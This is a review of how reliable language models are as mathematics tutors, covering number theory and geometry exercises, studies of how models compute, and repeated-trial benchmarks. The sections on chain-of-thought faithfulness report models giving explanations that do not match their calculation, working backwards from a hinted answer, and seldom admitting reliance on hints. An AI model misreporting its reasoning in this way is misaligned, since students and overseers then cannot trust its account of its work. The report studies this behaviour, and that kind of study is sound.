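# Language models as mathematics tutors: how reliable their step-by-step reasoning is on elementary number theory and geometry

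## What a mathematics tutor has to get right

Students use language models as mathematics tutors, asking for answers, explanations, and comments on their own attempts. A language model is a program trained to predict text piece by piece, and it can write a solution to an equation, with an explanation, because both are text. Zhang and Graf (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, give the example of Khanmigo, a tutor from the online school Khan Academy that leads students through problems by asking questions.

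Older tutoring software compares a student's steps with rules its makers wrote for each type of problem. It can teach only what they prepared, but it is dependable within that range. *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) puts the accuracy of traditional tutoring programs on its college algebra problems at 100%. A language model accepts any question in any wording, but it is not guaranteed to be right.

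Most models answer a mathematics question with a step-by-step solution, the written intermediate results that lead to a final answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, and its reasoning effort is how much of this work it does. The student often sees only the shorter solution written afterwards.

### Four abilities

Solving a problem is only part of teaching it. Researchers test at least four abilities, and a model can be strong in one and weak in another.

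Reaching the right answer is the easiest requirement to test. Final-answer accuracy is the share of problems a model answers correctly, regardless of whether its steps are right. A computer can check each answer by comparing two numbers, which is a large part of why so many studies report this measure.

Steps are harder to check than final answers because someone has to read them. A step error is a wrong line in a solution, whether or not the final answer is right. Zhang and Graf sorted step errors by cause. A procedural error is a slip in copying, arithmetic or algebra by a solver whose method is right. A conceptual error is a wrong method or a misunderstanding of the problem or a concept. They used a separate label for steps where the solver gets stuck. They judged each step given the lines before it, so a solver who works out 4 × 15 as 50 and then adds 3 to get 53 has made only one error.

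Diagnosis means finding the first wrong step in a student's work and the misconception behind it. The tutor also has to recognise when there is no wrong step.

The tutor then has to say something useful in the tutor reply, the single message sent in answer to a student's turn. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) draws on research into teaching to set out what makes a reply good. A good reply states nothing false, guides the student without giving the answer away, lets students try to correct their own mistakes first, and doesn't overload them with information. These aims can conflict. For example, a complete worked solution may be correct but leave the student with nothing to do.

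*MathTutorBench* tests most of these abilities on the same models with a set of seven tasks, and a high score on one task did not guarantee a high score on another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 90% of a set of school word problems but scored only 0.37 out of 1 at locating the first mistake in a student's solution. Qwen2.5-Math, a small model specialised in mathematics, solved 88% of the word problems, but an automatic scorer rated its replies to students above those of human teachers only 6% of the time. The scorer is imperfect (it rated an expert teacher's reply above a novice's in 84% of test pairs), but its error rate is far too small to explain so low a result. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are outdated, but the reason for testing the abilities separately still holds.

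Gupta and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and steps. Evaluators played students in 150 tutoring conversations with five OpenAI models, all now superseded. The final answer was right in 88.6% of the conversations, but reviewers judged only 56.6% correct throughout. Some of that difference is expected, because a conversation has many lines that can be wrong and only one final answer. But a false statement along the way can still mislead a student, even when the final answer is right.

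### Remainders, divisibility and congruence

Much of elementary number theory rests on division with remainder. To divide a whole number *a* by a positive whole number *n* is to write

*a* = *qn* + *r*, with *r* from 0 to *n* − 1.

Here *q* is the quotient and *r* is the remainder. For any *a* and *n*, there is exactly one such pair. Dividing 17 by 5 gives 17 = 3 × 5 + 2, so the quotient is 3 and the remainder is 2. The quotient can be 0. Dividing 3 by 4 gives 3 = 0 × 4 + 3, so the remainder is 3.

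If dividing *a* by *n* leaves remainder 0, then *n* divides *a*, or equivalently *a* is a multiple of *n*. Two numbers are congruent modulo *n* if they leave the same remainder on division by *n*. For example, 17 and 32 are congruent modulo 5, written 17 ≡ 32 (mod 5), because both leave remainder 2. Equivalently, two numbers are congruent modulo *n* if *n* divides their difference, and 32 − 17 = 15 is a multiple of 5. School problems mostly use this second form because it turns a question about remainders into one about multiples.

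One standard exercise is to find the least positive number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, 5 and 6. If *N* is any such number, then *N* − 3 is a multiple of 4, 5 and 6, and therefore of their least common multiple, 60. Since *N* − 3 can be 0, 60, 120 and so on, the least possible value of *N* is 3.

The textbook answer is often 63, which some wordings justify. Byju's, an Indian tutoring company, gives 63 for a version that asks for a number "greater than 3", where 63 is the smallest solution. Without those words, the usual recipe, "find the least common multiple and add the remainder", skips the first solution, 3.

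People easily overlook a quotient of zero. On NRICH's *Remainders*, a page of school problems with solutions sent in by pupils, one pupil concludes that 29 is the smallest number that is 1 more than a multiple of both 7 and 4. The number 1 also qualifies if 0 counts as a multiple. In a note beneath the solution, the editors correct the pupil's choice of letters but do not mention the missing 1.

Byju's makes a different mistake on another page, where it asks for the least number outright and answers 57, subtracting 3 from 60 instead of adding it. But 57 leaves remainders 1, 2 and 3. The arithmetic is correct, and the method would work for a different problem, in which each remainder is less than its divisor by the same amount. NRICH has such a problem, about a number that leaves remainder 9 when divided by 10, 8 when divided by 9, and so on down to 1 when divided by 2. Adding 1 to that number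 gives a common multiple of all the divisors, so the smallest solution is 2520 − 1 = 2519.

### An exchange about remainder 3

An invented exchange shows how one problem can require all four abilities. A tutor sets the exercise without the condition "greater than 3", and the student answers 3. The tutor replies that this is not quite right, because the least common multiple of 4, 5 and 6 is 60, and adding the remainder gives 63.

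The tutor's final answer is wrong, even though every calculation is correct and 63 does leave remainder 3 in all three divisions. A checker who tried only those divisions would pass the solution. The tutor made a conceptual mistake about the word "least" by taking the smallest positive common multiple when the problem also allowed 0.

Its diagnosis is also wrong, since it has found an error in correct work. Even a tutor that knows the answer is 3 can't tell from the answer alone how the student got it. The student may have seen that 4, 5 and 6 each go into 3 zero times, or may have copied the only remainder mentioned in the question. A good tutor would find out which, for instance by asking for the quotient when 3 is divided by 4. If the student answers correctly, the tutor can ask for the next number that works, which is 63. Finding it uses the method that the exercise was probably meant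 to practise.

If the student had said 57 instead, the tutor should keep to its own answer, perhaps by asking the student to divide 57 by 4 and find the remainder. A tutor that agreed with every answer would do well with the first student and badly with this one, so a test needs both correct and mistaken students.

Something like the failed exchange has happened with real models. In their algebra conversations, Gupta and colleagues noted four cases in which a model reached a wrong conclusion and then rejected a correct answer from the person playing the student, and three more in which a model marked a correct intermediate step as wrong. These counts are small and can't be used to estimate how often current models do the same.

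### Inscribed solids and the right cross-section

An inscribed solid sits inside another solid and touches it at the required points or faces. A cube inscribed in a sphere has all eight corners on the sphere. A sphere inscribed in a cube touches the centre of each of the cube's six faces. In a typical problem, the student uses the size of one solid to find the size of the other.

Problems about two touching solids are awkward to draw and hard to measure in three dimensions. The usual method is to cut both solids with a single plane and work with the resulting flat figure, called a cross-section. The plane should pass through points where the solids touch, because those points relate the measurements of one solid to those of the other.

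Suppose a cube with edge *a* sits in a sphere of radius 3. Cut along the plane that contains two opposite parallel edges of the cube. This plane goes through the centre, so it cuts the sphere in a circle of radius 3. It cuts the cube in a rectangle whose short sides are edges of length *a* and whose long sides are diagonals of faces, of length *a*√2. All four corners of the rectangle are corners of the cube, so they lie on the circle, and the rectangle's diagonal is a diameter of length 6. That same line is the cube's space diagonal, which runs from one corner through the centre to the opposite corner. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

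*a*² + 2*a*² = 36,

so *a*² = 12 and *a* is about 3.46. For a sphere of any radius *R*, the rule is *a*√3 = 2*R*: the space diagonal equals the diameter.

A plane through the centre parallel to one face looks just as natural but is misleading. It cuts the cube in a square of side *a* and the sphere in a circle of radius 3, but the square does not reach the circle because none of the cube's corners lie in that plane. A student who makes the conceptual error of drawing the square touching the circle will write *a*² + *a*² = 36 and find that *a* is about 4.24.

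Another student may pick the right rectangle and write *a*² + 2*a*² = 36, but drop the coefficient 2 when copying the line. This procedural error also gives 4.24. The student only needs to reread a line, whereas the first student needs to look again at where the cube meets the sphere. A tutor cannot choose between these kinds of help from the final answer alone.

The same approach works for cones and cylinders inside spheres. The useful plane contains the axis of the inner solid, so a cone appears as a triangle inside a circle.

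### From solving to slipping

By late 2026, how reliably a language model solves school problems has become a more interesting question than whether it can solve them. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in number theory. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of a generalized form of the hypothesis itself, made with the company's model Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that the Lean community certified the next day that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis. Yet strength on hard problems does not rule out slips on easy ones. *Humanity's First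 Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that the five best models got 96% to 98% of elementary tasks right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed on every repeat and every close variant. The researchers had chosen tasks that some model had already failed, most of them involving pictures, so these results do not give error rates for homework. The gap between the scores does show why reliability, meaning being right every time on repeated tries and close variants, should be measured separately. If a tutor were right 97% of the time and its slips were independent, the chance that thirty students asking one question each would all get a correct answer would be about 40%.

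### Kinds of evidence

No single type of study covers all four abilities.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of how models compute | Trace the activity inside a model as it calculates, and compare it with the explanation the model writes | Whether the written steps match the process that produced the answer |
| Repeated trials on easy problems | Pose the same problem and close variants of it many times | Reliability, which a single try can hide |
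| Tests by topic | Pose problems on, say, remainders or solids, then check the answers and sometimes the steps | Final-answer accuracy and step errors within that topic |
| Tests of diagnosing a student's error | Give a model a student's solution in which people have already marked the first wrong step | Diagnosis, apart from any skill in explaining |
| Ratings of tutor replies | Have teachers, or a program trained on human judgments, score one message at a time | The apparent quality of a reply, but not its effect on the student |
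| Tests of longer conversations | Have a person, or a simulated student (a language model that plays the student), talk with the tutor over many turns | Whether errors build up, and whether the tutor gives way to wrong claims |
| Trials with students | Compare students who use a tutor with students who do not, and test both groups | Learning itself, though seldom which feature of the tutor caused it |

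## Studies of how models calculate and explain

Most research into how language models calculate uses small models and short sums because they are the easiest to take apart.

### How a model reads a number

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or short strings of digits. The model receives only a code for each token. If 36 is a single token, nothing in its code shows that the number ends in 6 or comes just after 35. The model has to learn both facts from its training text.

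Model families split numbers into tokens differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. The paper cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens led to better arithmetic.

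*IGC* (2025) describes how Llama 3.1 splits long numbers into tokens of up to three digits, starting from the left, so 2519 becomes 251 and 9, while 25190 becomes 251 and 90. The token 251 stands for 2,510 in the first number and 25,100 in the second, so the model needs the length of the whole number to determine the token's value. People avoid this problem in column addition by lining up digits from the right.

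The way GPT-5 splits numbers into tokens seems to affect its mistakes. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that the model added long numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three, so that every token held exactly three digits. However, models that used single-digit tokens misaligned digits more often overall. Most numbers in school problems have three digits or fewer, so misalignment probably explains few mistakes on homework.

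### Adding 36 and 59

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that models that are good at arithmetic clearly separate two steps. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, and other layers, made of small units called neurons, combine it. To find out which neurons matter, researchers switch some off, or copy activity from one problem into another, and check whether the answer changes as they predicted. These interventions give stronger evidence than observing a pattern in the model's activity, because a model may contain a pattern without using it.

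Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used these methods on four models, including two versions of Llama 3. They found many neurons that each responded to a simple pattern and made answers that fitted it slightly more likely, rather than a general procedure like column addition or a memorised list of answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron raised the likelihood of every answer between 150 and 180. Other neurons responded to different patterns, such as an even first number, and together the neurons produced the answer 158. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems with that pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Many neurons also matched the problems that the model got wrong, but they raised the likelihood of the right answer slightly less.

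Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how such patterns fit together in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given 36 + 59, the model used two main paths at once, neither of which has a step for carrying the 1. One path estimated the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave a result near 92. The other found only the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Later layers combined the two results to give the correct answer, 95, which is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

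If the process were exactly this simple, a rough estimate of 89 instead of 92 would give 85, the closest number to 89 that ends in 5. A student who forgets to carry also gets 85, but for a different reason.

The model also uses the last-digit path outside ordinary sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it active when the model predicted the year of a journal article by, in effect, adding the volume number, 36, to 1959. When they replaced the "6 plus 9" activity with "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model uses that path. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes, so the example shows that the model can add this way but does not show how often it does.

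A second line of research examines how models store numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with six to eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They found that the models place each number from 0 to 99 on several circles, as well as along a line that tracks size. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, on the circle that repeats every 10, 36 sits six tenths of the way round and 59 nine tenths. Adding these gives one and a half turns, which ends at position 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the same addition ends at 95.

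The largest circle would be enough if the model could read it precisely. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account by the AI research company Goodfire, suggests that the small circles help to separate close neighbours such as 16, 17 and 18. The underlying paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), supports this idea. When the researchers switched off just two neurons that track odd and even numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, the model became more likely to give a neighbouring wrong answer.

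These accounts describe the same kind of process at different levels. The circle of ten can give an exact last digit, while the line and the largest circle can give a rough size. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) add a third description, in which separate groups of neurons handle units, tens and hundreds. They could change a digit of the answer by interfering with the matching group. The central step is still unexplained, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that turns two positions on a circle into their sum.

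Much larger models store numbers in a similar way. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined in *Convergent Evolution*, including DeepSeek-V3. The same periods appear in simple counts of how often each number occurs in text, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of skill. An older type of network showed the pattern strongly, but a simple classifier could not read remainders from its number codes any better than chance. In language models with up to 671 billion parameters, the same test recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

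### Why a remainder can be harder than a last digit

A number's last digit is its remainder modulo 10. The last digit also settles the remainders modulo 2 and 5, because 2 and 5 divide 10. Other divisors need more of the number. A four-digit number with digits *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* equals 1000*a* + 100*b* + 10*c* + *d*. Modulo 10, the first three terms are 0 and only *d* remains. Modulo 7, they do not disappear, because 1000, 100 and 10 leave remainders 6, 2 and 3:

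1000*a* + 100*b* + 10*c* + *d* ≡ 6*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + *d* (mod 7).

For 2519, the answer to the NRICH problem, the right-hand side is 12 + 10 + 3 + 9 = 34, which leaves remainder 6 when divided by 7. Changing any one digit by 1 would change that remainder, so a solver has to use all four. In the exercise with divisors 4, 5 and 6, the last digit determines the remainder for 5 and the last two digits determine the remainder for 4, but the remainder for 6 depends on every digit.

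This mathematical fact does not by itself show that a language model will struggle. A model with a single token for 95 could memorise that 95 leaves remainder 4 on division by 7, just as it could memorise the last digit. A specialised network can even find a remainder without dividing. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small network that learned to add modulo 113 by using a circle with 113 positions. To add 55 and 71, it moves 55 steps around the circle and then 71 more, which takes it past the starting point to position 13, the remainder.

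Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, answers calendar questions, which are remainder problems in everyday words. To find the month six months after August, the model added 6 and 8 to get 14, using neurons that it also uses for ordinary sums, and then converted 14 to February. Earlier researchers had found that models store the months in a circle, but the model did not get its answer by moving six places round that circle.

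Most of the errors came when the answer had to wrap round to the start of the cycle. With Monday as day 1, the model got 95% of weekday questions right when the sum was 7 or less, 88% when it had to subtract one week, and only 25% when it had to subtract two. The researchers also extracted the model's intermediate sums on questions about months. Even where the model had given the wrong month, they recovered the correct sum in 63% of their interventions. For "twenty months after October", for example, the model could reach 30 and then fail to convert it to June. It did even worse when asked directly for a sum modulo 7, 12 or 24.

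These results are consistent with the idea that a model built around tens is less accurate at remainders after division by other numbers, but they do not prove it. Few people write about what happens twenty months after October, so a lack of training examples may also explain some of the errors. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model makes the conversion, and they warn that other models may work differently. Their model also had to answer without writing any steps, so its scores are weak evidence of how often a current tutor gets a written remainder problem right.

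### An explanation that does not match the calculation

After Claude 3.5 Haiku had correctly added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got the answer. It described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens to get 9. The researchers traced the calculation again with this question included and found that the model had used the same internal parts as before. They attribute the mismatch between its explanation and its calculation to training. A model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, while its way of calculating emerges separately as training adjusts its internal connections, so it can learn to calculate without learning to describe how it does so.

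The explanation is still good teaching because every step is correct, the student can use the method on other numbers, and a teacher can check it. The model's own method would make a worse lesson because it depends on an estimate that the student has no clear way to produce. Similarly, a human teacher who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 may explain it as 7 × 7 plus another 7, and the student learns something true about multiplication.

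When a model answers first and explains afterwards, its explanation is not reliable evidence of how it reached the answer. The model may attach a standard method to an answer it reached in another way, and if the answer is wrong, the explanation may hide the cause. A student's written steps help a teacher judge how the student worked, because the answer normally comes from those steps. Students and teachers can still check each line of a model's explanation as mathematics.

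### Whether written steps reflect the computation

Most step-by-step solutions give the steps before the answer, which changes what a model can do. Each line it writes becomes part of the text it reads while producing the next line. To find the remainder when 2519 is divided by 7, it can write out a long division and do one small calculation at a time. The experiments on sums and calendar questions mostly left out these written steps, which reasoning models use heavily.

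Written steps can still leave out or misstate what led to the answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer. In one common test, they add a hint to the question and check whether it changes the answer and whether the model mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

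*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a mathematical problem in which the prompt suggested that the answer was 4. Researchers who traced the model's computation found that it had worked backwards from that answer, writing the intermediate value 0.8 because it would lead to 4. This is a risk for tutoring because a student who asks a model to check a wrong answer gives it the same kind of hint.

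The same paper describes cases in which a model writes a mistaken step and does not correct it in writing, but still gives the right final answer. A student who followed the written steps carefully would get a different answer. A test of final-answer accuracy would still give the solution full marks.

Researchers disagree about how serious these failures are. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) accepts that written reasoning may be unfaithful, but argues that it can still influence the answer and that measured faithfulness can be much higher under other criteria. Hint tests also measure a particular kind of omission, the failure to mention a hint. A model can leave out the hint and still write mathematically sound steps, which may be all a student needs.

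*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but that a model may go on writing long after it has settled on an answer. If so, the steps for an easy sum may be the least informative about how the model got its answer, because it could have found the answer without them. On a harder problem, the model is more likely to rely on the steps, and a mistake in one of them is more likely to affect the final answer.

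Reasoning models appear to explain their answers more faithfully than ordinary models do. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, but the comparison tested only hints that invited the model to agree with the user. The paper also cites evidence that a model's working may be more faithful than the output it then shows, so a student who sees only the finished solution may be reading the less faithful of the two.

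Software may eventually help detect when a model's written reasoning doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares a model's internal activity with its visible reasoning as both develop. The two developed more similarly when the reasoning was faithful, especially near the end. The comparison used TruthfulQA, a set of general questions that invite common misconceptions, so it does not show whether the method would catch a misleading step in a geometry solution.

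## Repeated trials on easy problems

A test score is usually an average over one attempt at each problem, so a score of 99% can result from two different faults. The model may slip at random on one answer in a hundred, or it may always solve 99 problems out of 100 and always fail the remaining one. A student who gets a random wrong answer will probably get the right one by asking again, but if the model always fails a problem, every student in the class will get a wrong answer to it. Researchers have to pose the same problem several times to tell these faults apart.

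### Two ways to count repeated tries

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* tries is right, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* are right. If a model is right with probability *p* on each try and its errors are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

For a model that is right 90% of the time, four tries give a pass@4 of 99.99% and a pass^4 of only 65.6%.

Pass@k suits tasks where attempts can be checked. When a computer checks a proof line by line, a thousand failed attempts waste only time, and one success is enough. A student usually gets one answer and can't check it, so pass^k is closer to what a tutor needs. This is one reason a model can help prove new theorems and still make mistakes on homework.

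The same multiplication works for a set of different problems. If a model is right 99% of the time on each problem and its errors are independent, its chance of completing a 20-problem worksheet without an error is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Thirty students with a different worksheet each would receive about six wrong answers between them. To get a whole worksheet right 99% of the time, the model could make only about one error in 2,000 problems.

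### Errors in the answer keys

To measure error rates that low, researchers need tests with almost no mistakes of their own, and the older school-level tests had many. The best known is GSM8K, which has about 8,500 word problems for grade-school pupils. By early 2025 the best models answered about 95% of them correctly. Many researchers attributed the remaining errors to faulty questions and moved on to harder tests.

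Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked whether that was true. They gave several leading models the questions from fifteen older test sets, six of them mathematical, then read every question on which at least one model disagreed with the answer key. They corrected the key where it was wrong and removed questions that contradicted themselves, lacked information or had more than one reasonable reading.

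| Test set | Questions checked | Removed | Answers corrected | Errors by o1 after cleaning | Errors by GPT-4o after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp (one operation) | 159 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SingleEq (one equation) | 109 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MultiArith (several operations) | 174 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| SVAMP (reworded simple problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
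| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 22 |

*o1 at high reasoning effort; GPT-4o in its August 2024 version.*

In the GSM8K sample, 27 of the 300 questions were flawed, a larger share than the best models got wrong. One question mentions both ten and twenty cow stalls and then asks how many cows are in eight of them. Another depends on whether a starfish counts as a fish. The true number of flaws may be higher, because a bad question would go unnoticed if every model agreed with the answer key.

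Cleaning the GSM8K sample cut the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the apparent mistakes came from flaws in the test. The rest were real, and all 24 models, including the reasoning models, still got at least one of the 274 remaining problems wrong. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't come. She invites 16 friends, and each bag costs $2. The answer is 16 × 0.75 × 2 = $24, but ten models answered $18, the result of taking off the missing quarter twice.

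A second pattern was rounding up after an exact division. An older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked how many six-seat buses would carry 4,422 students. It correctly calculated 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737, wrote that a fraction of a bus is impossible, and rounded up to 738 as if there were a remainder. Vendrow and colleagues generated similar problems and found that the model made this error more often when the quotient had few divisors, and 20% of the time when it was prime. A handful of real exam questions would probably not have revealed a fault this specific.

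Newer models have replaced all of these, so the error counts are out of date. The sets are also too small for a perfect score to rule out occasional errors. A model with a true error rate of 1% would answer all 100 cleaned SingleEq problems correctly about 37% of the time.

### The same problem with different numbers

Models may also have seen popular test questions and their answers during training. One remedy is to change the details of the questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. They tested 25 models on the resulting 50 versions of the 100-question test.

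Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, scored more than 12 points higher on its best version of the test than on its worst, but chance alone can produce a spread of that size. The model averaged 79%. If it had a 79% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on 100-question tests would have a standard deviation of about 4 points. The actual standard deviation was about 3. The spread is therefore weak evidence that the model is especially sensitive to the numbers in a problem, though a student who gets an unlucky version still receives wrong answers.

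The average scores were more controversial. Most models did worse on the variants than on the original problems, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign that models imitate solutions from their training data instead of reasoning. The strongest models' results gave little support to this idea. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the variants, while o1-preview fell from 96.0% to 92.7%.

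Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models, using statistics that allow for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder, and weak arithmetic is a different problem from failing to reason. When the researchers accounted for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. All 20 models were small and old by 2026 standards, so the dispute is mostly about how to interpret the 2024 results.

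In a second experiment, *GSM-Symbolic* added details that sound relevant but don't change the answer, and accuracy dropped much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On problems like this, GPT-4o scored 63.1% and o1-preview 77.4%. School problems often include unnecessary information so that students learn to ignore it, and a tutor that makes this mistake teaches them to use it instead.

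Later models still do slightly worse when the numbers change. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) ran each model at least five times per problem and compared its accuracy on GSM-Symbolic with its accuracy on GSM8K. OpenAI's o3 scored 2.2 points lower on GSM-Symbolic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.9 points lower. GPT-5 scored 1.3 points lower at medium reasoning effort and 1.7 points lower at minimal effort. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) also found a drop in every newer model it tested on these problems.

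Singh and colleagues also rewrote the stories, turning a spreading plague into a spreading rumour, for example, while keeping the numbers and the answer the same. When both the numbers and the story changed, accuracy was on average 8.3 points lower than on GSM8K. This gap probably overstates the models' difficulty, because the researchers filtered out many of the rewritten problems that three older models had all solved, and some of the new wording may be unclear. In one example, Priya "spent $1100" and ended up with 1% of her money as change. The intended answer treats $1100 as the amount she started with, but a careful reader could take it as the amount she paid and get a different result. Like the flawed questions in GSM8K, this example shows how hard it is to write hundreds of word problems that can each be read only one way.

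### An exam of elementary tasks

Kelly and colleagues used both repeated trials and variants of each task in *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026. It has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family has an original task and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but require the same skill. One task is to count the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Eighteen models answered each prompt six times, without a calculator, web search or code execution.

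For a task to be included, at least one model on a test panel had to fail it, and at least three out of four people had to be able to solve its original version without tools. Most of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished writing the tasks, so few of these models' mistakes influenced which tasks were selected.

Little of the exam is school mathematics. Its "Math & Algorithmic" group has 40 families, but 32 involve tasks such as sorting lists, editing strings of letters and following formatting rules. Three families, or 12 prompts, test basic arithmetic, and five more test ideas such as units and comparing sizes. None of the prompts is a tutoring exchange. The grader, another language model, compared only the final answer with the answer key.

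The strictest score is the chance that a model gives 16 right answers in a row, four to each prompt in a family. The researchers estimate it from six tries at each prompt. Suppose a model gets three prompts right every time and the fourth right five times out of six. Only five of the 15 ways to choose four tries from six exclude the wrong answer, so that one error in 24 answers lowers the family's score from 100% to 5/15, or 33%.

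People would find this standard hard too. Those who tried the original tasks got 90.8% of the final selection right. At that rate, a person whose errors were independent would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to repeat tasks, so we can't compare people and models directly.

| Model | Mathematics and rules, highest effort | Mathematics and rules, low effort | Vision, highest effort | Vision, low effort |
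|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 57.2% | 90.2% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.5% | 95.8% | 77.3% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5% | 55.1% | 69.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 77.7% | 62.4% | 58.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.3% | 21.1% | 26.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 46.5% | 27.8% | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30.0% | 13.2% | 21.3% | 7.1% |

*Chance of 16 right answers in a row across a family, for seven of the 18 models. The last three are small, fast models.*

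At their highest effort, the best models are close to perfect on the mathematics group. Every model in the table does worse on vision, and about 73% of all wrong answers came from misreading an image, for instance by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. If a student photographs a worksheet or a geometry diagram, the model may misread the problem and give a correct solution to a different one. Tests on solid geometry have to separate these misreadings from errors in spatial reasoning.

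### What lower effort does

Lower reasoning effort reduces reliability most on tasks that the best models otherwise handle well. GPT-6.2 Astra drops from 98.3% to 57.2% on the mathematics group. Its single-try accuracy, averaged over the whole exam, drops only from 97.8% to 94.9%, a change most readers of a results table would overlook. Both results are possible because small error rates compound over repeated tries. A model that is right 96.6% of the time has a 57% chance of being right on all 16 of 16 independent tries.

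Gemini 4 Neon hardly changes, probably because "low" effort means different things for different models. At low effort, Neon still wrote an average of 787 tokens of reasoning per answer, compared with 29 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14 for Astra. Companies count these tokens differently, but that can't explain such large gaps. Reasoning length alone doesn't determine the score, since Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote about as much as Neon at low effort and scored only 21.1%.

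A small amount of reasoning can raise scores substantially. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 2.2% on the mathematics group with no reasoning, 56.5% at low effort, and 69.6% at high effort. Across all 18 models, moving from low to the highest effort added an average of 19.6 points on the three arithmetic families, although three families are too few for a precise estimate.

On vision tasks the gain was much smaller, and some models did slightly better at low effort. Reasoning helps a model carry out a procedure it has started correctly, but it can't recover a detail the model misread in the picture.

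### Two kinds of wrong answer

To find out why models failed, the researchers had a language model identify the main cause of error in one wrong answer from each model for each prompt it had failed. A second language model agreed on the main cause in 84% of cases. The labels are approximate, but two patterns in them matter for teaching.

In 132 cases a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure in text, and 111 of these involved the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. A student who follows the working will reach the right result and then see the tutor give a different answer. A confident student may spot the mistake, but one who is unsure may decide that the method was wrong.

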